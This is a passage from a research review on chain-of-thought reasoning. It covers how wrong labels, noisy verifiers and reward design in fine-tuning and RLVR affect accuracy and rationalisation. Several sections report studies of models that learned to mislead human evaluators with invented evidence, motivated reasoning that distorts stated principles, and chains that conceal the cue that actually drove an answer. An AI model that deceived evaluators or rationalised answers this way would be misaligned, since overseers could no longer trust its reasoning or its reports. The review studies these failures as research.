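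The researchers took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a strong model write good reference answers. Another model then wrote chains leading to those answers under different instructions. The obvious remedy was to tell it not to reveal the answer until the end. The researchers' own remedy had the model first write a skeleton, a list of abstract steps such as "plan" or "calculate the ratio" with no results filled in, and then expand it into a chain. The answer stayed visible throughout. The table gives rescaled scores, where lower means less anchoring:

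| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond linking question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the chain depend more on the answer. The paper compares this to people who think of a white bear because someone told them not to. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Skeletons lowered all three scores.

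The researchers also fine-tuned models on the chains and tested them on tasks unlike the training questions. In the last row of this table, a teacher model specially trained to use skeletons wrote the chains:

| Training chains | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.1% | 70.0% | 64.1% | 73.3% |
| No extra instruction | 49.5% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
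| Do not reveal the answer | 51.0% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 52.5% |
| Skeleton first | 53.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Skeleton, trained teacher | 56.6% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 59.2% |

The paper suggests that backward chains teach a direct, confident style that fails when the model does not already know the answer. The 8B model's collapse on competition mathematics is consistent with this, but the training questions contained little mathematics of that kind, and the table omits chains written without seeing the answer. In a separate test on open-ended questions, such chains scored only slightly better than plain backward chains (45.2 against 44.0). Much of the collapse could therefore come from the change of subject. Skeletons usually helped, though on AIME the larger model gained nothing from them until a trained teacher wrote the chains.

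The reference answers in this study were all meant to be good, so applying its findings to wrong labels is an inference. A skeleton would not correct a wrong label, since the chain must still end at that label. It might even make the chain more persuasive by removing signs that the model worked backwards. A better safeguard is to have the model write a chain before it sees the label, then compare the two. If a sound chain ends in "negative" and the label is "positive", there is reason to check the label.

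### Training on chains that end in wrong answers

If a wrong chain taught only errors, training on many of them should make a model worse. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that it often makes small models better. They had Gemma-2-27B solve mathematics problems many times, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on different selections of chains:

| Training chains | Accuracy on competition-style mathematics |
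|---|---|
| Human solutions, all correct | 17% |
| Model's chains, right answers | 23% |
| Model's chains, wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% deliberately flawed, rest with right answers | 18% |
| 50% flawed | 14% |
| 75% flawed | 12% |
| 100% flawed | 8% |

Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 12% with no examples in the prompt and 17% with four. On school word problems, fine-tuning on chains with wrong answers raised its accuracy to 40%, compared with 38% for chains with right answers and 29% for human solutions. Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations to reach a target number. Accuracy there was 36% with right-answer chains and 16% with wrong-answer chains. The fine-tuned figures are the highest test accuracy reached during training, which inflates them all.

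Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why training on chains with wrong answers can help. The first is that model-written text resembles what the student model would write anyway, so it is easier to learn from than human solutions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on school word problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after training on the dataset's solutions but rose to 94.6% after training on correct solutions it had written itself. Chandra and colleagues' second reason is that many chains with wrong answers contain mostly good steps. Of ten such chains they inspected, six had only minor problems, while four of ten chains with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

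*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) also reports gains from training on wrong chains of reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 30.7% of problems on the first try before training and 43.8% after training only on a smaller model's failed attempts.

Unlike rationalisations of a wrong label, these chains are failed attempts to find the right answer, so their good steps work towards it. A chain written backwards from a wrong label has to include at least one faulty step to reach that label. The deliberately flawed chains, with their invented formulas and false lemmas, may be a closer match, and training on those alone left the model worse than it started. But Gemma wrote them to be wrong in general, not to justify a particular label.

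### Confidence after training on wrong chains

Both studies of wrong chains measured only accuracy. No study found so far fine-tunes a model on chains that support wrong labels and then measures its confidence or how often it revises wrong answers. The closest work on confidence, *Know When You're Wrong*, measures calibration after supervised training, but for its tasks with written reasoning it deliberately trains only on chains that reach the right answer.

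*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state low confidence after a wrong answer, but to reproduce reasoning and answers only from correct responses. This seems a sensible way to use wrong responses without teaching the model to imitate them.

However, it depends on knowing which responses are correct, so wrong labels would reverse its effect. If the dataset labels the example film review as positive, a chain with the correct interpretation of the joke counts as an error, and the model learns to assign it lower confidence. The model also learns the reasoning that explains the joke away, and higher confidence in it, because that reasoning counts as correct.

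## Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from text it writes itself instead of text in a dataset. A wrong label can therefore teach a wrong answer only if the model sometimes reaches that answer on its own. When it does, training strengthens the model's argument for that answer.

### How a label becomes a reward

The most popular RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem:

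1. The model samples a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16.
2. A program called a verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the recorded label, and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes every token in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

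The formula for the third step is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the true answer to a problem is 12 but the recorded answer is 21. Of eight rollouts, five reach 12, two reach 21 and one reaches 15. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two rollouts that reach 21 get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the five correct solutions get the same penalty as the one that reaches 15.

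The size of the advantage depends on how many rollouts match the wrong label:

| Rollouts that match | Advantage if matching | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A wrong label that agrees with a confident error discourages the rare chain that revises the error. If seven rollouts reach the wrong answer and the eighth corrects itself, the correction receives the heaviest penalty in the table. If the model is so confident that every rollout reaches the wrong answer, the label has no further effect.

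The penalty applies to every token in the rollout. Suppose the film review from the earlier example is wrongly labelled "positive". A chain that first favours "positive", then identifies the joke and switches to "negative" becomes less likely, including the passage that identifies the joke. A chain that explains the joke away becomes more likely. Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a genuine misreading and a rationalisation that both end in "positive" receive the same advantage.

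### Labels within and beyond the model's reach

This arithmetic explains why Yang and colleagues distinguish active wrong labels, which the model sometimes produces, from inactive ones, which it does not. In the example, 21 is an active label, while 4,096 would probably be inactive.

A label can be active in one round of training and have no effect in the next. If the model gives the wrong recorded answer with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* rollouts matches it is:

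*P*(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The chance that at least one of eight rollouts gives a particular answer is 34% if the model gives that answer 5% of the time, and 94% if it does so 30% of the time.

Whether a wrong label is active also depends on the task and the source of the error. When there are only two labels, most models will sometimes produce the wrong one. When the answer can be any number, a typing error in the answer key will often be inactive. An annotator's mistake that comes from a common misconception is more likely to be active, because the model may share the misconception.

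Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced right labels with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model had produced during training. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, where the model scored 24.8% before training:

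| Share of labels wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, the remaining 80 problems still raised accuracy by more than 11 points, whereas 90% active labels left the model worse than before training. Between 30% and 70% noise, accuracy under the two kinds of noise differed by less than two points, so the distinction mattered less in that range than the theory might suggest.

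### Replacing labels during training

Early in training, the model often finds the right answers to mislabelled problems. With half the labels active and wrong, its most common answer became right for more than 60% of the mislabelled problems as well as the correctly labelled ones. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that learning to solve correctly labelled problems also improves the methods that the mislabelled ones need. Their analysis gives a limit on the noise that this carry-over can overcome:

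tolerable noise rate = γ*G*₁ / (γ*G*₁ + *G*₂)

Here γ is the strength of the carry-over, and *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one-third.

The proof assumes that the model initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answer in the label. This assumption fails when the model is confident in that wrong answer, so the result does not apply to the errors most likely to persist.

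Yang and colleagues used the early gains to design Online Label Refinement, which corrects labels as training proceeds. It records the most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that reach it. After an initial phase, it replaces the recorded label with that answer if two conditions hold:

- **Rising agreement:** A straight line fitted to the answer's share over time slopes upwards by more than a set threshold.
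- **Consistency:** The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the training so far.

At 50% noise, the method raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% with active ones. Averaged over all five noise rates, the gains were 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. With active labels, however, the refined model did better at 50% noise (41.9%) than at 30% (38.7%), probably because of differences between training runs.

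More than 90% of the replacement answers were correct in the test with 50% active noise. Using only one of the two conditions lowered this figure by about 20 percentage points.

Small-loss selection, a standard method for noisy labels, cut average accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% at 50% active noise. It keeps the items with the lowest training loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels more easily. In RLVR, a low loss often means that every rollout got the same reward, so the method selects problems from which the model can learn little.

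Online Label Refinement relies on growing agreement, one of the measures of confidence described earlier. If the model becomes steadily more confident in the same wrong answer, that answer meets both conditions, and the method could replace a correct label with it. The high average accuracy of the replacements suggests that this was uncommon on these problems, but the average does not show what happened on the ones where the model started out confident in a wrong answer.

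### Random mistakes and fixed wrong labels

A verifier can also make mistakes when the label is right. It may reject 12/36 because the key gives 1/3, or accept a program that passes a weak set of tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier's reliability with a single index:

*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. *J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often.

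Their mathematical model of GRPO describes how *p*, the probability of a wrong solution to a problem, changes during training:

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so wrong solutions die out if *J* is above 0 and take over if it is below 0.

Suppose half of a model's solutions are right. With a perfect verifier, the average advantage of right solutions is 2 higher than for wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.5 and the difference shrinks to about 1. Training still favours right solutions, but more weakly. Rad and colleagues therefore claim that noise affects the "rate" of learning but not its "fate" as long as *J* is positive.

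They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with different amounts of artificial noise in the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, which supports the predicted boundary at zero. The runs covered the data only twice, so they are weaker evidence that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy. The theory also requires the model to find a correct solution occasionally, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen.

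A fixed wrong label behaves differently from a verifier that errs at random. Random mistakes fall on different rollouts each time, so over many attempts the right answer still earns more reward. A wrong label rejects the right answer every time. The index can be worked out for each kind of label:

| Recorded label | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | *J* for that problem |
|---|---|---|---|
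| Right | All | None | 1 |
| Wrong, inactive | None | None | 0 |
| Wrong, active | None | Those that match the label | Below 0 |

In the example with the recorded answer 21, the verifier rejects all five right solutions and accepts two of the three wrong ones, so *J* is −0.67. If 20% of the problems in a dataset were like this and the rest had right labels, the average *J* would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.67) = 0.67. The theory predicts that the model will learn the wrong answer on each mislabelled problem unless learning from other problems prevents it, even though the verifier looks fairly reliable on average.

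The same difference limits methods that correct for noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for every problem and response. Given a false-positive rate ρ₀ and a false-negative rate ρ₁, they calculate:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

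With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Averaged over random mistakes, the reward is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO normally subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply the corrected values directly. A second version needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers.

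Both versions brought accuracy close to that of training with clean rewards, and Cai and colleagues report that they also worked when the noise violated their assumptions. On a problem with an active wrong label, however, the wrong answer would still get a reward of 1.29 every time and the right one −0.14, and the correction cannot identify which problems these are.

Real verifiers also make systematic errors. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model verifiers accepted 35–67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic about noisy rewards, but also notes that verifier errors are neither uniform nor independent.

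### How much noise a model can tolerate

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much harm wrong labels do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that some models tolerate many wrong labels. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and replaced up to 90% of the labels with wrong ones. With up to 30% wrong, most results stayed close to those for clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects, and Qwen models got worse on the graph puzzles, once half the labels were wrong.

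Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong labels reduced accuracy at every noise rate they tested. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than after clean training when 10% of labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong.

Shao and colleagues (2025) claimed that training entirely on wrong labels came within 5 points of training on clean labels on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Zhu and Kang started from this claim, checked 20 of the "wrong" labels by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format.

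They then filtered the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong labels with that list. The researchers checked samples by hand until they found no judge errors in 100 cases. The filter removed 16.4% of the data, which is hard to reconcile with the first sample, where 8 of 20 labels were right. If only 16.4% of the labels had been right, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more right labels about once in 100 tries. The first sample may have had unusually many right labels by chance, or the filter may have missed some, in which case the study understates the harm from wrong labels.

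The two studies made their noise in similar ways but checked it differently:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wrong labels | The trained model's most frequent wrong answer | Wrong answers from the model they then trained |
| How they identified wrong answers | Comparison with the dataset's answers | Comparison with an expanded list of valid answers, then a judge and hand checks |
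| Problems | Usually 2,048, all of which the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts | 12,769, on which the model had given a wrong answer |
| Highest noise rate | 90% | 100% |

If the comparison with the dataset's answers missed equivalent forms or second solutions, some labels that Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong were correct, and their models would look more tolerant of wrong labels than they are. Their choice of problems may also have made the models more tolerant. The model could already solve each problem some of the time, so training had correct solutions to reinforce whenever the label was correct.

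The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Rahman and colleagues call a model robust at high noise if it improves on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang compare noisy training with clean training. Yang and colleagues' results could support either description. With 70% active noise, their model gained 10 points over its starting accuracy but finished more than 9 points below the model trained with 10% inactive noise.

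Zhu and Kang also found that a model trained only on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded merely for putting its answer in a box. Most of the improvement from noisy training may therefore come from learning the expected format or from using abilities the model already had.

Replacing the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 gave a much worse result, with accuracy falling 6.7–27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This seems to conflict with the idea that labels the model rarely reaches do little harm. The harm may come from the very large advantage given to a rare match. If a single rollout in a group of 16 matches the random number, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and the dataset has no correct labels to counteract the effect. The study did not test this explanation.

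Newer algorithms did not remove the harm. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the labels wrong, including Cai and colleagues' second correction, which they supplied with the true noise rate. None improved accuracy by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1–7.3 points below clean training. This conflicts with Cai and colleagues' success, but their main tests used random verifier mistakes, whereas Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong labels. The analysis of *J* for individual problems would predict this difference in results.

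Real annotation errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them (62%). Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7–12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang tested all five on a separately corrected benchmark, so the difference does not come from correct answers being marked wrong.

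The studies suggest that models often improve despite many wrong labels, but usually less than they would with clean ones. The main exception is Rahman and colleagues' evidence that 30% noise does little harm. It would be more convincing if they had verified the wrong labels as thoroughly as Zhu and Kang did.

### Shorter chains and narrower answers

The chains of reasoning in Zhu and Kang's models also became shorter as label noise increased. On the AIME competition problems, they averaged 1,343 tokens after training on clean labels and 932 after training on only wrong labels. Zhu and Kang interpret this as weaker reasoning. Shorter chains could contain less checking, but their length doesn't show whether the models stopped looking for errors or just wrote more concisely.

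Zhu and Kang ran a more informative test, in which each model tried a problem several times and was counted as solving it if any attempt was right. The model trained on wrong labels scored slightly higher than the untrained model when each had one attempt, but up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Training had apparently made some right solutions so unlikely that the model no longer found them. A model that rarely produces the right solution has less chance of revising a wrong one.

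The model also earned 149% more reward when training on wrong labels than on right ones, and the entropy of its token probabilities was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model gets rewarded for errors it already favours and stops exploring alternatives. The higher reward follows partly from the design, since the wrong labels were the model's own earlier answers. The lower entropy is better evidence that the model explored less, but it describes the model's writing as a whole. Zhu and Kang did not measure how confident the model was in each answer before it wrote its chain of reasoning, or how often the chain changed that answer.

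### Whether the chains support the answers

Most studies of noisy rewards measure accuracy and do not examine the chains of reasoning. Rahman and colleagues did examine them, using a language model to judge whether each chain was consistent with its answer and contained the information needed to justify it. Llama models often reached right answers in mathematics through chains that did not support them, while Qwen's chains usually supported its right answers.

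This measure, like Wan and colleagues', would miss a rationalisation whose chain and answer agree. The comparison suggests that models whose chains already support their answers poorly are more vulnerable to noise. It does not show that noise damages chains, because it mainly used models trained on eight correctly labelled problems.

When trained on eight mathematics problems, a Llama model came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps but improved far more on new problems. Llama's reward also rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers instead of learning to solve problems.

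They then tried to make Llama more robust before reinforcement learning. They trained it further on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on verified chains of reasoning. The resulting model improved even when 70% of labels were wrong, and more of its chains supported their answers. When they fine-tuned it on final solutions without the reasoning, it improved only modestly under noise. The chains evidently helped, but they taught the model mathematics and longer reasoning as well as better support for its answers, so the experiment does not show which of these made it robust.

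### Training that rewards a convincing defence

A verifier that checks only the answer gives no extra reward for a persuasive chain, but a person who reads the chain might, even when the answer is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained to predict people's judgements provides the reward.

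In one experiment, a small Llama-2 model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. After RLHF, they accepted its answers more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of its answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a more general reward, based on people's preferences between chatbots, this share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

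The trained models selected or invented evidence for their wrong answers and made consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. These look like rationalisations, but the experiment did not test whether different reasoning would have changed the answers. The models could also have learned to choose answers that are easier to argue for. The results do establish that reward errors can unintentionally favour persuasive defences of wrong answers when the person or model giving the reward reads the argument.

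*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used the term "RL-induced motivated reasoning" for models whose training on user feedback had changed their justifications as well as their behaviour. The paper cautions against drawing firm conclusions from its examples, because the written reasoning may be unfaithful.

### Motivated reasoning without a reward for it

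*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that rewarding answers alone can lead to rationalisation. Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to favour particular conclusions. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. The reward depended on the recommendation and the required format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

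After training, the model had to reason through a list of principles that favoured the opposite choice. Over ten rounds of training, it followed the principles less and less, and in its chains of reasoning it increasingly misread them or played them down. In one example, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, partly because "I may not even need it in a year".

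The pattern appeared in all five settings, which included harmful requests and choices between safe and risky options. Howe and Carroll trained one model towards risky choices and another towards safe ones, and both distorted principles that opposed their training, so the effect doesn't depend on one option being easier to defend.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each chain from 1 for genuine reasoning to 5 for fully motivated reasoning. One of the researchers rated 50 chains on the same scale, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of Gemini's. But Gemini was given the principles along with each chain, so it could usually detect when the model was violating them. Some of the rise in its scores may therefore reflect more violations rather than more motivated reasoning.

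A second test is less affected by this problem. Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of the Llama model whether each response followed the principles, first showing it only the answer and then adding the chain. With responses from later in training, the copy was more likely to spot a violation from the answer alone but approve the same answer after reading the chain. Gemini made this error in at most 2 of about 60 cases. The chains had become more persuasive to the small Llama model, even though training had not rewarded persuasion.

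Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, because a chain could accurately report reasoning that was itself biased towards a conclusion. Under the definition used here, such a chain would still be a rationalisation if the trained preference had fixed the answer and the stated reasons made no difference. Howe and Carroll did not test this by changing the reasons. In four of the five settings, the prompt asked the model for the response it thought was right before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend its first choice. A stricter prompt without this step usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly.

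The study used one small model and ran each experiment once. Its rewards were consistent rather than mislabelled, and the conflict came from instructions given after training. Howe and Carroll leave open whether a model would behave this way if only 5% of its training examples rewarded the unwanted behaviour.

Random label noise is unlikely to reproduce their conditions, because it does not favour any particular conclusion. Systematic noise comes closer. If annotators had marked most sarcastic film reviews as positive, training would repeatedly reward "positive" for such reviews. The model might then explain away a joke it could otherwise have understood, much as Howe and Carroll's model explained away its principles. No study found so far has tested this.

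## How far the findings carry across tasks and models

Many of the results so far come from one or two small models on a few tasks. How far they generalise depends partly on what a model can check by reasoning. A model can check its work exactly in the subset and letter-counting tasks, but if it misunderstands the idiom behind the joke in the film review, it can only reread the review with the same misunderstanding. Subjective labels are even harder to check, because careful people may disagree about the answer.

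Wan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since all three of their models gained more from reasoning on algebra than on everyday questions. But algebra questions also differ from everyday ones in difficulty and in how often a model's first answer is right.

### Questions with less to check

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses tasks on which earlier work had found that chains help little. It compares answers before and after the chain in eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests but not to reason at length), some were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and the rest were distilled models trained to imitate chains from DeepSeek-R1.

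The distilled models changed 65% of their first answers, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after the chain for one 32-billion-parameter model of each type:

| Questions | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Qwen3, reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
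| Everyday knowledge | 87% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 19% → 86% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 69% → 78% | 71% → 78% | 47% → 78% |
| Law-school reading passages | 87% → 82% | 86% → 89% | 86% → 86% |
| Graduate-level science | 36% → 47% | 42% → 63% | 38% → 61% |
| Law-school logic games | 34% → 36% | 32% → 89% | 37% → 80% |

The distilled model's 67-point gain on everyday knowledge is weak evidence about confident errors. Its first answers to these five-option questions were no better than chance, and distilled models had an average normalised entropy of 0.59 on them, compared with 0.13 for reasoning models. The low starting score may come partly from how the researchers made the model answer immediately, since the same model got 86% of the reading questions right without a chain.

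Qwen3's results are better evidence that the task matters. It must have corrected at least 84% of its wrong first answers on the logic games, by the formula used earlier. Its accuracy on everyday knowledge fell slightly, so the figures don't show that it corrected any there. The logic games state rules that a model can test each possible arrangement against. Yet Qwen2.5 gained only two points on the same games, so rules help only if the model can use them. Many of Qwen3's first answers to the games were probably guesses, and the study does not report how often it corrected confident wrong answers.

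### Chains that guide an answer without explaining it

Because an unchanged answer does not prove rationalisation, Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the probability of the final answer after every step. This probability usually stayed flat in the instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions. It rose in the distilled models, often sharply at the last step.

The researchers take that late rise to mean that the model needed the whole chain. It could also mean that the last step stated the answer, since Garcia and Welch et al. both found that a stated answer strongly affects what follows.

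They then planted one of two cues pointing to a randomly chosen option: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, or a block of data about the question with an answer field. Among answers that switched to the cued option, they estimated how often the chain of reasoning mentioned using the cue, adjusting for switches that would have happened by chance. The instruction-tuned models almost never mentioned using it, scoring 0 to 0.11. The reasoning models scored 0.33 to 0.72, and the distilled models 0 to 0.51.

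In two of the distilled models, chains that did not mention using the cue still raised the probability of the cued answer. In the reasoning models, the cued answer was already probable before the chain began, even when the chain cited the cue. A chain can therefore influence an answer while omitting a major cause of it, or accurately report a cause without changing the answer. An answer probability that stays flat during the chain cannot distinguish a rationalisation from an accurate report of a decision already made.

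*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar view of the wider literature. It argues that a model's internal states explain the evidence better than either its written chain or the amount of computation it uses, but offers this as a working hypothesis rather than a conclusion that holds for every task.

### Tasks on which people disagree

If people reasonably disagree about a label, a model should ideally reflect how their answers divide. Chen and colleagues tested whether chains help with this, using ChaosNLI's 100 human answers per item. They had seven open reasoning models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, each answer after reading chains written by all seven. This let them separate the effect of the chain from that of the model reading it:

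score = average + effect of the reader + effect of the chain + remainder

They applied this to the accuracy of the top answer and to the distance between the model's spread of preferences and the human one. The table shows how much of the variation between pairings came from each source. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one statement follows from another, while αNLI asks which of two events better explains a story:

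| Items | Accuracy: chain | Accuracy: reader | Spread: chain | Spread: reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| αNLI | 99.4% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 76.9% |

The chain explained almost all of the variation in the top answer, while the reader explained most of the variation in how preferences were spread over the options. On αNLI, average accuracy ranged only from about 86% to 89%, so the chain explained 99% of the variation within a range of about three points.

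Much of the chain's influence probably came from its ending. On MNLI, the chain accounted for 4% of the variation in accuracy when the readers saw half of it, 65% when they saw nine-tenths, and over 99% when they saw all of it. The chains usually ended by stating an answer, which the readers could copy. Chen and colleagues did not test how much the reasoning contributed with those statements removed.

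Chen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that confident models often did not follow a contrary chain. But Wan and colleagues used smaller models without reasoning training, and they looked separately at cases where the chain contradicted a strong belief. Chen and colleagues averaged over all items, including those where the reader already agreed with the chain.

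The measure of spread is also limited because it does not use the model's actual probabilities. Models give each option a raw score, and the usual conversion to probabilities exaggerates the differences, turning scores of 20, 15 and 12 into about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. Chen and colleagues instead divided each score by the total, which gives 43%, 32% and 26%. A second conversion gave similar results on MNLI, but it also flattened the differences. The study is therefore better evidence of how a model ranks the alternatives than of how confident it is.

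Reasoning did not reliably improve agreement between the top answer and the human majority either. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 67.2% for GPT-OSS-20B but fell from 70.5% to 61.4% for Seed-OSS-36B. Some of the answers newly counted as errors may be defensible minority readings.

### New facts against an old conclusion

A chain may also have to handle evidence that arrives after the model has answered. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until a new fact overturns it. For example, a reader told that birds fly may conclude that a particular bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin.

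The researchers generated 900 conversations about things with made-up names, so that models could not rely on remembered facts. A program worked out the right answer after each new fact, which avoids the problem of wrong labels in the answer key. Some conversations used default rules with exceptions, and others used properties that pass down a family tree of categories. They measured bias in cases where the model had just answered "yes":

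bias gap = accuracy after a supporting fact − accuracy after a defeating fact

| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 point | 7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 points | 36 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 points | 48 points |
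| Gemma-4-31B | 9 points | 25 points |

The two Qwen3-32B rows are the most useful comparison because the model is the same. Turning on reasoning nearly removed the gap, so chains can help a model give up a conclusion. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but it had a large gap on default rules and none on inherited properties. Reasoning training therefore doesn't guarantee revision, even on closely related tasks.

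A preference for "yes" would also produce the gap that Sadhu and colleagues call confirmation bias. A model that always answered "yes" would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, for a gap of 100 points. The test would be fairer if it included cases where a model had answered "no" and then received a fact restoring the conclusion, but the analysis leaves those out.

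After each answer about default rules, the researchers also asked whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95% of the defeating facts as weakening it but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time, which the paper describes as knowing without revising. However, where the right answer changed, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer only 2% of the time. It may have revised late, or moved to "unknown" when the right answer was "no".

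The researchers then reversed the order of the two questions, to see whether judgements about the evidence depended on having answered first. For four of the five models they report, these judgements became much less accurate:

| Model | "Weakened" correct, answer first | "Weakened" correct, answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 89% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 73% | 29% |
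| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 80% | 41% |

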